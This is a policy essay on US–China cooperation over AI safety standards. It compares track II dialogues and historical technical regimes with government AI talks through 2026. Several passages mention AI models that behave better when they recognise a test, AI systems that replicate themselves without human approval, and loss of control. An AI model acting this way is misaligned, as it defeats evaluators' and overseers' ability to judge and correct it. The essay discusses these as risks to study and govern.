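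The agenda focuses on general-purpose AI and leaves out narrow systems such as self-driving cars, where the American and Chinese governments have agreed on the most. But parts of it come closer to ordinary reliability than the IDAIS statements do. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, drawing on industry practice and guidance from jurisdictions including the United States and China. For example, an agent should have access only to what it needs for its task, and people should be able to trace its actions and interrupt it. Casper and Mindermann think some of the principles are much easier to apply than others, and managing groups of interacting agents is still largely a research problem.

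Preventing AI from producing sexual images of children may be an even better subject for a shared standard. Casper and Mindermann describe the science of doing this as comparatively mature. The field still lacks standardisation, wider adoption, and safeguards that people cannot easily remove from a model. Both governments already ban such images, so they would disagree little about what counts as a failure.

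Casper and Mindermann also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, researchers have already solved part of the problem, but developers lack reasons to use the solutions. Agreement among scientists will not give developers a reason unless a regulator or a customer acts on it.

The countries at the 2023 British summit commissioned a regular review of the scientific evidence. For the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed and had full control of the content. Yao and Zhang were among the senior advisers to the 2025 edition, alongside researchers at American universities, including Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley.

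The report reviews evidence without recommending policies, which should make it easy for governments to support. However, the newsletter article *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026) reported that China backed the new edition but the United States declined to.

The dialogues, the research agenda and the evidence review also draw on the same small group of people. Eight of the 14 members of the 2026 Singapore steering committee had signed at least one IDAIS statement, including all four founders, and Bengio chairs the evidence review. Their shared support for better testing is therefore not independent confirmation. However, an epistemic community might look like this in its early years, with a few people carrying the same ideas from one forum to another.

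In Haas's terms, the weakest part of this community is its way of judging evidence. Marine chemists in rival countries could measure the mercury in a water sample and expect similar results, but Casper and Mindermann call AI evaluation an "immature field". A shared test method would give the researchers themselves a way to settle disagreements about whether a model was close to a red line.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

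Since 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held a track II dialogue on AI and national security. The dialogue addresses military questions directly rather than starting with civilian standards.

The meetings are private, and little about the 2026 sessions is public. In a podcast that Brookings recorded in Geneva that summer, Hass and Edelman drew on seven years of the dialogue to discuss why sustained contact mattered and whether official talks might resume. Privacy lets a former general speak more freely than in a published statement, but outsiders cannot check whether the participants agreed on anything or whether their governments listened.

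Other track II groups publish more. In October 2025, American and Chinese former officials and experts met in Beijing for the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy. They discussed sensitive subjects, including semiconductors, and still issued a joint text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

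At a public Brookings event a year later, experts disagreed somewhat about how to begin. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now because the two sides saw the risks differently and lacked the necessary data. He said standards, principles and guidelines were a more realistic subject. Sheehan suggested technical exchanges on how to test for loss of control and how to deal with models that recognise when they are being tested. These questions are technical, but they concern a danger that both governments may treat as a national security matter.

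Kyle Chan of Brookings stressed that official talks are needed because they show that China's leaders have given a "green light". On this view, private dialogues can prepare ideas, but Chinese experts cannot take those ideas very far without their leaders' permission.

### Joint papers and the obstacles to writing them

Joint research is less visible than a signed statement, but it may do more to create shared methods. Bucknall and colleagues' count of co-authored papers shows China as the leading foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, when it overtook Britain. The count leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so it misses most of the current boom in AI. A paper with both Chinese and British co-authors counts once for each country, and the figures do not separate work on robustness from work on other safety problems.

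Concordia AI's more recent count found rapid growth in Chinese papers on frontier safety, but it doesn't measure collaboration with Americans. Neither count can rule out that Chinese researchers are publishing more while working less with foreigners.

Researchers who want to collaborate face several obstacles. Bucknall and colleagues describe national guidance under which academics should check their partners for military links and against sanctions lists, and consult export-control rules. In May 2025 the US State Department said it would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. That year the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, added a second site in Mexico City, partly because some researchers had trouble getting American visas.

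The dialogues have continued despite these obstacles, and have avoided some of them by meeting outside the United States. No Chinese participant needed an American visa for the two Singapore conferences or for the IDAIS meetings, which were held twice in England, twice in China and once in Italy. A Huawei employee contributed to the 2026 agenda alongside staff of American companies, despite the sanctions on Huawei. Joint papers are more vulnerable to these obstacles, because they may require months of work together and the exchange of unpublished code.

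### Who takes part and what follows

The participants are not a representative sample of AI researchers. The organisers invite people who are willing to discuss extreme risks, and researchers who regard loss of control as science fiction have little reason to attend. It is therefore unsurprising that the participants agree these risks are serious. The statements show that some leading scientists in both countries hold the same views, but not how common those views are.

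Gardels defends the meetings by arguing that only "disinterested scientists" with inside knowledge of the technology have the moral weight to restrain companies and governments. He co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which helped host the Venice meeting, so he is not neutral. His description fits only some of the signatories. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, and an Anthropic researcher and a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun signed in Shanghai. These signatories have a financial interest in the rules, though their involvement may make the promises easier to carry out.

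Some Chinese participants are also close to their government. Fu Ying, who signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, is a former vice foreign minister, and two CAICT staff signed in Shanghai. Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* relays a press report that treated the presence of Chinese officials at the Beijing meeting as a sign of tacit endorsement. These participants would find it hard to contradict official policy in public, so their signatures are poor evidence of independent scientific opinion. But they do suggest that the Chinese government finds the text acceptable. These participants are also well placed to pass ideas to ministries, and Haas's Mediterranean scientists were most effective when they were close to power.

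The organisers portray this access to senior officials as a strength. On the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account. In Shanghai, the scientists met senior officials again after their technical discussions. Neither meeting's account mentions a commitment from the officials.

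The record of follow-up is poor. The request that a third of AI research money go to safety dates from 2023, and the signatories repeated it in Beijing. Two years later, Casper and Mindermann found that investment in capabilities was still outpacing safety work. Companies also made safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that compliance was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their commitments. More encouragingly, the same article reports that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a detailed process for managing the risks of frontier models, along with their own test results.

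In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Tsinghua researcher Dong Ting argues that Chinese, American and other scientists should work out together which capabilities to test and how outsiders can check the results without seeing a model's weights. This could partly address the problem of unkept promises. Dong accepts that it would not remove politics, because somebody still has to decide where to set the red lines and where to get the test data.

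### Traces in official texts

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, states that expert meetings, including those at Ditchley Park and in Beijing, informed later negotiations between governments. Testing this claim requires looking for particular words.

The closest match comes from the Seoul summit. In March 2024 the scientists in Beijing said that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Ten weeks later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU named an AI system that replicates and adapts "without explicit human approval or permission" as a severe risk. The similar wording and close timing suggest a connection.

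But the idea was already circulating, since the evaluator METR had used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023. No published drafting record shows that the ministers' officials borrowed the phrase from the scientists. Even if they did, it did not produce an agreement between the two governments, because the United States signed the Seoul text and China did not.

Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, also urged the Seoul summit to agree on red lines and cited an early edition of the international evidence review in support, according to *Concordia AI at the AI Seoul Summit*. He did not sign an IDAIS statement until the following year, which suggests that the ideas were spreading through the wider community rather than from one document.

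Later resemblances are weaker. The Venice group asked states to recognise one another's safety frameworks. In July 2025 the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai released an action plan that proposed shared platforms for mutually recognised safety testing, as reported in *Special Edition*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. But "mutual recognition" is a standard term in trade policy, so Chinese officials could have adopted it without the scientists' suggestion.

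Official statements have also raised concerns similar to the London group's. WAIC's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) mentions the threat that frontier AI poses to critical infrastructure. In May 2026, a few weeks after the London meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes the announcement as part of a wider convergence among governments, without crediting the scientists. A simpler explanation for the timing is that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had just shown a large advance in hacking ability, which alarmed both scientists and officials.

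The clearest effect so far may be on institutions. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to the safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others had set up. The association gives foreign testers somebody to approach in China. Singer and colleagues warn that it faces substantial challenges at home and growing tension abroad.

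## Whether earlier technical regimes eased or outlasted political conflict

Rival states have kept several technical arrangements running through invasions, sanctions and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Arrangements that led them to settle a security dispute are much harder to find. The historical record therefore gives more support to the view that cooperation on AI reliability standards could survive political conflict than to the view that it would ease such conflict.

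### Functionalism and spillover

The ambitious case comes from *functionalism*, the theory that states which solve practical problems together come to cooperate more widely. The Romanian-born British scholar David Mitrany set it out in *A Working Peace System* (1943). He proposed separate international bodies for tasks such as shipping and aviation, each with the members and powers its task required. Governments could join them without first agreeing on a world constitution. He expected that as people came to rely on these bodies, they would lose more from war and national borders would matter less.

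In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), Ernst Haas described how one shared task in the European Coal and Steel Community created pressure for another. After six countries removed their tariffs on coal, differences in railway charges still distorted the trade, which gave producers a reason to want common transport rules too. Companies and trade unions began to take their demands to the new institutions, whose officials welcomed the added work, a process known as political spillover.

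Critics such as Hoffmann replied that governments stop the process when it reaches security. France had already done so in 1954, when its parliament rejected a plan for a European army two years after the coal and steel body started work. By the mid-1970s, Haas himself thought the theory had become a poor guide to events in Western Europe. The theory is also unlikely to apply to the United States and China, because they share no institution with powers comparable to the coal and steel body's that companies could lobby.

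A downturn in relations directly tests whether technical cooperation can survive a crisis. It is harder to show that cooperation spreads to more difficult subjects, because a political thaw can produce both a technical agreement and an arms treaty without either causing the other. Famous cases also tend to be the ones that lasted, so they probably make technical cooperation look sturdier than it is.

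### Warships at close quarters

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships and aircraft shadowed one another so closely that some collided. The two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the Moscow summit of May 1972. It requires ships to avoid collisions, use standard signals and keep clear of each other's formations. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, it also bars simulating attacks and shining spotlights on the other side's bridge. The agreement gave both navies some protection against a captain's mistake that might look like an act of war, without requiring them to give up any ships or weapons.

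A crew can see for itself when the other side breaks the rules. Naval attachés pass on complaints, and the two navies discuss them at an annual review.

The IncSea agreement faced its first serious test after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that when the USS *Harlan County* went to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea in April 1980, the United States counted six Soviet violations in eight days and two more soon afterwards. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the Soviets might then accuse the United States of breaking the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The Americans went to Moscow but refused the usual lavish entertainment outside the capital.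 Their hosts were somewhat hurt and repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

The reviews changed how both navies behaved. In 1983 US Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment, "those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. Lehman was defending his own navy's diplomacy, but he had little reason in 1983 to praise the Soviet navy.

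The agreement has not stopped dangerous encounters. Winkler's book on the subject lists over 300 incidents since 1972 between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies, according to Bogart's review, *Incidents at Sea*. In April 2016, two Russian attack aircraft made repeated low passes over the USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. Congress had by then restricted military cooperation with Russia over Ukraine, but the two navies still met in Rhode Island in July 2017. The US Navy announced another round of consultations in 2021, after the pandemic prevented the 2020 meeting. A few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Winkler thought the strain could justify withdrawing from the agreement, but noted that its negotiators had designed it for such times.

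The Soviets wanted the text to fix minimum distances between ships and aircraft. The Americans refused, and both sides settled for general rules of conduct. Leaving out the numbers made agreement easier, as it did for the UN driving rules, but commanders still have to judge whether a low pass at high speed is a threat. The Naval Institute article suggests fixing distances now, since radar and satellite navigation make them easy to measure.

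Cooperation did spread somewhat. In 1973 the two governments extended the rules to civilian ships. After Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988, the governments agreed on a shared interpretation of the right of passage through territorial waters, and in 1989 they signed a wider agreement on dangerous military activities. However, the later agreements dealt with similar accidents, and by the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev had transformed Soviet foreign policy. The original agreement also resulted partly from better relations, since Nixon and Brezhnev signed their first treaties limiting nuclear arms at the same summit.

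### Satellites that listen for distress calls

Cospas-Sarsat is a satellite system that locates people in distress at sea, in the air or on land. A beacon on a crashed aircraft or sinking ship sends out a radio signal. As a satellite passes overhead, the frequency it receives shifts, like the pitch of a passing ambulance's siren, and a computer uses the shift to locate the beacon. Later satellites also use other methods.

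The United States, Canada and France were developing one satellite system for locating distress beacons, and the Soviet Union was developing another. In November 1979, their agencies agreed in Leningrad to make the two compatible, so that each country's satellites would relay signals from everyone's beacons. More satellites meant better coverage and a shorter wait for rescue. Levesque, head of the system's secretariat, writes in *Cospas-Sarsat 1979-2009 A 30-year Success Story* that the partners exchanged no money and transferred no technology. They also excluded from the joint project a frequency used mostly by NATO military aircraft, which the American satellites relayed and the Soviet ones did not.

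Soviet troops entered Afghanistan a month after the Leningrad meeting, but all four partners ratified the agreement in 1980. The Soviet Union launched the system's first satellite in June 1982. That September, the satellite helped Canadian rescuers find three survivors of a plane crash in British Columbia. Their plane was over 50 miles off its planned route, according to *History of the SARSAT program* by NOAA, which runs the US part of the system.

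Other participants would soon notice if a country stopped relaying signals, because their ground stations would no longer receive them. Governments also now have more reason to stay. In 1988 the four governments signed a treaty that promised continuous service, free to people in distress. According to Levesque, this eased the political pressure that used to return whenever a new budget needed approval. The promise also allowed the UN's maritime agency to require satellite beacons on large ships from 1993, so a government that withdrew would now endanger its own sailors.

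The Cospas-Sarsat search-and-rescue satellite system survived the end of the Soviet Union, whose obligations Russia took over in January 1992, and it has survived the war in Ukraine. Two more Russian satellites were ready to join in November 2025, according to Interfax's *Russia's Meteor-M satellites to be engaged in Cospas-Sarsat int'l search and rescue* (2025). In November 2022, a month after Washington sharply restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers, China signed a declaration that added six of its satellite payloads to the system. Cospas-Sarsat (2026) reports that the system has 45 participants and has helped rescue at least 67,000 people since 1982.

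Cospas-Sarsat, the satellite system that detects distress beacons, is probably the best example of durable technical cooperation between rivals, but it would be a poor model for a missile-warning system. In 2024 only about one beacon activation in 29 came from a real emergency. Rescue services can tolerate that because a false alert usually leads to some phone calls or a wasted flight. There is also little sign that the cooperation spread to political issues. The partners added countries, satellites and better beacons, all for the same task.

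### Nuclear operators after Chernobyl

Nuclear plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident. WANO says they did so because they realised that "an event at one plant impacted every plant". The association gave Soviet operators access to Western experience and gave Western operators some protection against another accident that would turn voters in their own countries against nuclear power.

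The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) began with visits between plants. The World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power* reports that within two years, staff from every nuclear plant in the former Soviet Union had visited plants in the West, and Western staff had visited every Soviet plant. WANO then introduced peer reviews, in which engineers from other plants watch a station at work and recommend changes. By the end of 2009, every commercial nuclear plant in the world had been reviewed at least once.

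Operators also report problems to one another. If others need to act quickly, an operator reports an event before it knows the cause and sends a full analysis later. Six days after the Fukushima accident began in 2011, WANO asked the world's other plants to check for similar weaknesses, and all of them replied in detail within two months.

WANO has no power to close a plant. If an operator ignores a review, the association can send people back and eventually confront the company's board. Operators modelled WANO on an American body that has more leverage, because its ratings affect what plants pay for insurance. WANO's reviews are confidential. In World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows*, two successive chairmen said that operators need this privacy to speak openly. Engineers from a rival country can therefore see how a plant runs, but the rival's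 government and public cannot easily learn what the engineers found.

The war in Ukraine has split WANO's regional work but not ended it. In March 2022 WANO's board agreed to move Ukraine's nuclear operator from the Moscow centre to the Paris one, according to Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022). The Chornobyl plant, whose accident had led to WANO's creation, completed the same move that July, according to Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022). Espreso, a Ukrainian news outlet, says the final reason was that the Moscow centre had not issued a statement condemning Russian actions at Ukrainian nuclear sites.

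The Moscow centre still runs peer reviews and technical meetings. World Nuclear News' *Peer review of floating nuclear plant 'ranks it on par with Russia's* (2026) reports that a team of 13 spent two weeks in July 2026 reviewing Russia's floating nuclear power station. The plant's owner, Rosatom, said the team found fewer things to improve than in 2022, but the review is confidential, so outsiders cannot check this. Construction World's *Global Nuclear Experts Collaborate on Equipment Repair* (2026) reports that an April meeting on repair documents drew participants from Russia, India, China, Turkey, Armenia and Belarus. None of these countries belongs to the EU, and only Turkey belongs to NATO.

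Western experts have kept some access to Russian plants through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN body. British and French specialists served on a team that reviewed two reactors at Novovoronezh, according to Rosatom's *An OSART Mission Begins at Novovoronezh NPP to Assess Operational Safety*. The visit took place in January 2025, almost three years into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine (IAEA, 2025).

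More than thirty years of shared safety work did not stop Russian forces from seizing Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022. This is discouraging for anyone hoping that technical cooperation will ease political conflict. Bellona (2026), an environmental organisation that follows Rosatom closely, argues that the occupation exposed gaps in the international arrangements for nuclear sites in wartime.

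### Airliners over China

American work with China on aviation safety had a commercial motive from the start. Chinese airlines had a run of fatal crashes in the early 1990s while they were buying large numbers of Boeing aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing and other American companies helped train Chinese pilots, inspectors and managers, and China modeled many of its rules on American ones. A 2005 agreement and its 2017 procedures let each regulator rely on parts of the other's work when approving aircraft and components.

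China gained safer airlines. After a crash at Yichun in August 2010, its airlines went more than eleven years without another fatal passenger accident. The United States gained a growing market for its aircraft and greater safety for Americans who flew in China. Compliance is fairly visible, since a country can hardly hide an airliner crash. The FAA also assesses how well other countries supervise their airlines, and airlines from a country that falls short cannot add new services to the United States.

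Chinese regulators had learned from the FAA, but they did not always wait for it to act. In March 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX abroad, China became the first major country to ground the aircraft. The United States did so two days later, after most of the world had acted, so in this instance the Chinese regulator protected passengers sooner.

Technical work between the United States and China continued as relations worsened. When a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed in March 2022 and killed all 132 people on board, American investigators took part in the inquiry, and a laboratory in Washington helped recover data from the flight recorders. International rules give the country that made an aircraft a right to participate, so the two governments did not have to negotiate American involvement during a crisis. But openness had limits, as China had not published a final report three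 years after the crash.

The cooperation has not kept aircraft out of political disputes. During the 2025 trade conflict, China temporarily stopped its airlines from accepting new Boeings, and the United States suspended some exports of engine technology for the C919, a Chinese airliner. The C919 had entered service in 2023 without American certification. As with cars, the two countries could share much of a safety system while fighting over sales.

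### A nuclear security centre near Beijing

The Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security, outside Beijing, trains people to protect nuclear material from theft and sabotage. China and the United States agreed on it in 2010 and opened it in March 2016. China paid 65 per cent of the cost and the United States 35 per cent, according to China Daily's *Nuclear training center on display* (2016).

American laboratories helped to design a mock nuclear plant where guards can practise. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Chinese nuclear security center opens with help from Sandia Labs*, their central principle was that intruders should need more time to steal the material than guards need to reach them. If thieves need 12 minutes to cut through the doors and guards need 8 minutes to arrive, the protection works in theory. An engineer can teach this principle without revealing how long the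 doors would last at any real site.

China gained training for its expanding nuclear industry, and the United States gained some assurance that terrorists would not obtain Chinese material. More than 50 joint training sessions and exchanges preceded the opening, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Secretary Moniz and Chinese Atomic Energy Authority Open New Nuclear* (2016). But American officials could see only what China showed them, and a good exercise at a mock plant is limited evidence of how well the guards at a real plant would perform.

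The work also stopped short of the most sensitive sites. The Belfer Center's *Towards Deeper U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation* noted in 2016 that the two countries had made great progress everywhere except the military sector, which arguably mattered most. An earlier exchange between their weapons laboratories had come closer to that sector and led to a joint demonstration of nuclear safeguards in Beijing, but it ended in 1999 after a congressional report accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets.

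Official engagement on nuclear security has since lapsed again. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), American restrictions from 2018 also ended commercial projects, including a plan by Bill Gates's company TerraPower to build its first reactor in China. Experts have met several times since 2018, most recently at the centre in July 2026. According to NTI, they discussed the use of AI to detect intruders, the security of small reactors and norms against attacks on peaceful nuclear sites. Thorpe (2026) reports that participants still found plenty to agree on although official channels were down. However, the participants cannot commit either government to anything.

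Nuclear history offers one possible example of technical cooperation having wider political effects. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) argues that cooperation between American and Chinese scientists helped China become a responsible nuclear state. China took on new commitments in the 1990s and signed the treaty banning nuclear tests. But Washington had tied nuclear trade to some of these commitments, so the prospect of reactor sales, which a reliability standard cannot offer, may explain as much as habits of cooperation do.

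### Two American policies on space

In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz, three years after Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed an agreement on cooperation in space. The engineers had to build compatible docking equipment and learn each other's procedures. Both governments gained a public symbol of détente and a possible means of rescuing stranded crews.

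US-Soviet space cooperation lost its symbolic value when détente ended. President Reagan let the space agreement between the two countries lapse in May 1982 in response to martial law in Poland. About five weeks later, the Soviet Union launched the first satellite for Cospas-Sarsat, a joint search-and-rescue system, and that project continued. Both efforts involved the same governments and the same general field, but the rescue system had a continuing job to do. The two governments signed a new space agreement in 1987.

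Cooperation on the International Space Station has lasted better because neither the United States nor Russia can easily run the station alone. American solar panels supply much of the Russian section's power, and Russian spacecraft have provided much of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit. American and Russian crews have continued to live there throughout the war in Ukraine.

By contrast, a law passed by Congress in April 2011, known as the Wolf Amendment, barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China unless Congress specifically authorised it. Its sponsor, Representative Frank Wolf, cited espionage and human rights. Congress has since renewed the restriction, though later versions let NASA seek exceptions if it certifies that a project carries no risk of leaking sensitive technology. China has never taken part in the International Space Station and has built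 its own station.

The United States worked more closely in space with the Soviet Union, which had thousands of nuclear warheads aimed at American targets, than it now does with China. The severity of a rivalry does not determine whether technical cooperation is possible. A legislature can forbid cooperation, and a ban is easy to maintain when no existing service depends on the work. Even so, NASA exchanged orbital data with China in 2021 to reduce the risk of a collision between their spacecraft at Mars.

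### The conditions for lasting cooperation, and how AI compares

| Case | Exposure to the same accident | Visible compliance | Secret content | Continuing work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents at Sea | High: either side's mistake endangers both | High: crews witness violations | Low: the rules cover conduct | Annual reviews of frequent encounters |
| Cospas-Sarsat | Moderate: anyone may need rescue | High: others receive the signals | Low: the joint project left out a military frequency | A daily rescue service |
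| Nuclear operators | High: one accident discredits all plants | Moderate: only visiting engineers see | Moderate: reviews stay confidential | Reviews and event reports |
| Civil aviation | High: both countries fly the same aircraft | High for crashes, lower for their causes | Moderate: aircraft designs are valuable | Flights, inspections and repairs |
| Nuclear security centre | Moderate: stolen material could cross borders | Low: China chooses what to show | High at military sites | Training, which China runs alone |

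The ratings are rough, and there are too few cases to show which condition matters most. The nuclear security centre has the weakest ratings and, as one would expect, has lost its official American partner. But the operators' association has lasted despite its confidentiality, so a regime can apparently survive without fully meeting every condition.

AI meets the condition of *shared exposure* only in some areas, such as missile warning and open-source software that developers in both countries use. A flaw in that software can affect all of them, just as a fault in one aircraft type threatens passengers in every country that flies it, so engineers would have an immediate reason to warn one another. AI companies may also fear that one firm's accident would discredit them all.

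Compliance with AI reliability standards is harder to see than compliance with the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. A naval officer can film an aircraft that flies too low, but nobody can watch a rival's engineers skip a test. Uncrewed ships are the most promising exception, because other crews could see whether a drone boat kept its distance and used the right signals. Horowitz and Scharre proposed an agreement on autonomous incidents modelled on the 1972 agreement. Crews would not know why a drone boat had swerved, but the 1972 agreement did not require navies to establish a captain's motives either.

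Rival states can also test each other's openly published models, within limits. American testers can download a Chinese model and measure how often it fails without Beijing's permission. Chinese testers cannot do the same with the leading American models, whose developers keep the weights secret. Neither side can examine a model that the other's armed forces use only on their own networks. Even with full access, testers could underestimate how often a model fails because, unlike an aircraft, it may behave better when it recognises a test.

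Secret content is easy to remove from some AI work but almost impossible to remove from the rest. The designers of the rescue satellites could leave out a military frequency and the satellites would still find lost sailors, but a general-purpose model has no separate military part. Standards for keeping records or stopping a malfunctioning agent avoid much of this difficulty, as the early permissive action links did.

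AI cooperation most obviously lacks *continuing work*. SC 42 and the UN vehicle forum meet regularly, but they write documents, and neither operates a service whose failure people would notice within a day. An incident channel would help in an emergency, but officials would get little practice with it if they used it only then.

AI developers could set up a more regular exchange, modelled on the nuclear operators' reports. They could send one another a short notice when an agent does something dangerous, before they understand why, and an analysis later. They might begin with civilian failures that reveal little about a model's design, such as an agent that deletes a customer's records after misreading an instruction. Developers would have a reason to stay in the exchange when relations between their governments got worse, because if they left they would stop receiving warnings about faults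 that might also affect their own products. Companies would still have to trust competitors not to publicise their mistakes, and their governments would have to let them report failures to a rival's industry.

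## What the US–China government talks have covered

American and Chinese officials have held formal talks on AI since May 2024. Their governments have agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, that talks on AI should continue, and that they need a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. They have not announced any agreement on how to test AI. The closest they have come was in November 2026, when the US Treasury Secretary said he expected the two sides to compare testing methods.

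### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. Their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and compared their approaches to AI safety and risk management, which is close to what supporters of reliability standards recommend discussing. The two governments then published separate accounts. In its account, the United States raised the misuse of AI, including by China. In its own, China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and favoured the United Nations as the main forum for governing AI. The delegations issued no joint text and announced no date for a second round.

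Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments said the two leaders affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that military AI should be handled prudently and responsibly. This was the two countries' first agreement on AI, and it concerned the most sensitive subject. A general discussion of AI safety six months earlier had produced no agreement.

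One reason may be that the Lima statement did not require either side to give up a weapon, change a plan or let anyone inspect a computer. The statement also left out the systems that inform a nuclear decision. A president with full control of the arsenal could still order a launch because an unreliable warning system falsely reported an attack.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Under President Trump, the talks have run mostly through trade negotiators. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase Chinese officials have repeated since. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a joint protocol to keep the most advanced AI models away from terrorists, but China's list of results from the next summit does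 not mention one.

When Bessent met Chinese officials on 19–20 September to prepare for Xi's state visit to Washington, the Americans made a more specific proposal, an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Diplomats and security officials had run the earlier Geneva meeting.

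Late on 25 September, the last day of Xi's visit, the White House published the visit's results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its list the next day in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Both texts announce a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a bilateral communication channel for incidents.

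*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows small differences between the two passages. The American one calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese one calls them the "AI Dialogue" and promises it "in November 2026". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, but Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to adopt the term, yet the Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "AI" in English. An official who took the American term in its usual sense might think the channel covered only superhuman systems, though the difference is harmless as long as everyone knows the two names mean the same thing.

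The White House text does not define what counts as an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

The Chinese list also includes a separate promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Two days later, China's commerce ministry listed an arrangement for the AI dialogue among ten results of the trade talks. The other results included tariff cuts on $30 billion of imports and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027 (Li, 2026, *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US*).

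### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He said in prepared remarks, quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), that the Americans expected the two sides to share best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and ways to keep people in charge of the technology.

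An exchange of best practices need not lead to a common standard. Each side could learn how the other organises a red team without changing its own methods. Developers also test advanced models before release largely to find dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking. Bessent did not say that the exchange would cover the separate question of whether a model does its ordinary work consistently.

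Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that the two leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". Without a definition, the term could cover anything from a ban on AI-designed pathogens to a promise to answer each other's calls.

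The next day Bessent described a firmer understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the trip's main achievements. Xinhua's account mentions neither guardrails nor military AI, although Xi's remark about human control is consistent with what Bessent described.

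If Bessent's description is accurate, the understanding extends the Lima statement beyond nuclear weapons, but its wording is weaker. An officer who has ten seconds to approve each target that a computer proposes is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. The word "major" also excludes small incidents that may lead to major operations, such as a drone boat firing on a patrol by mistake.

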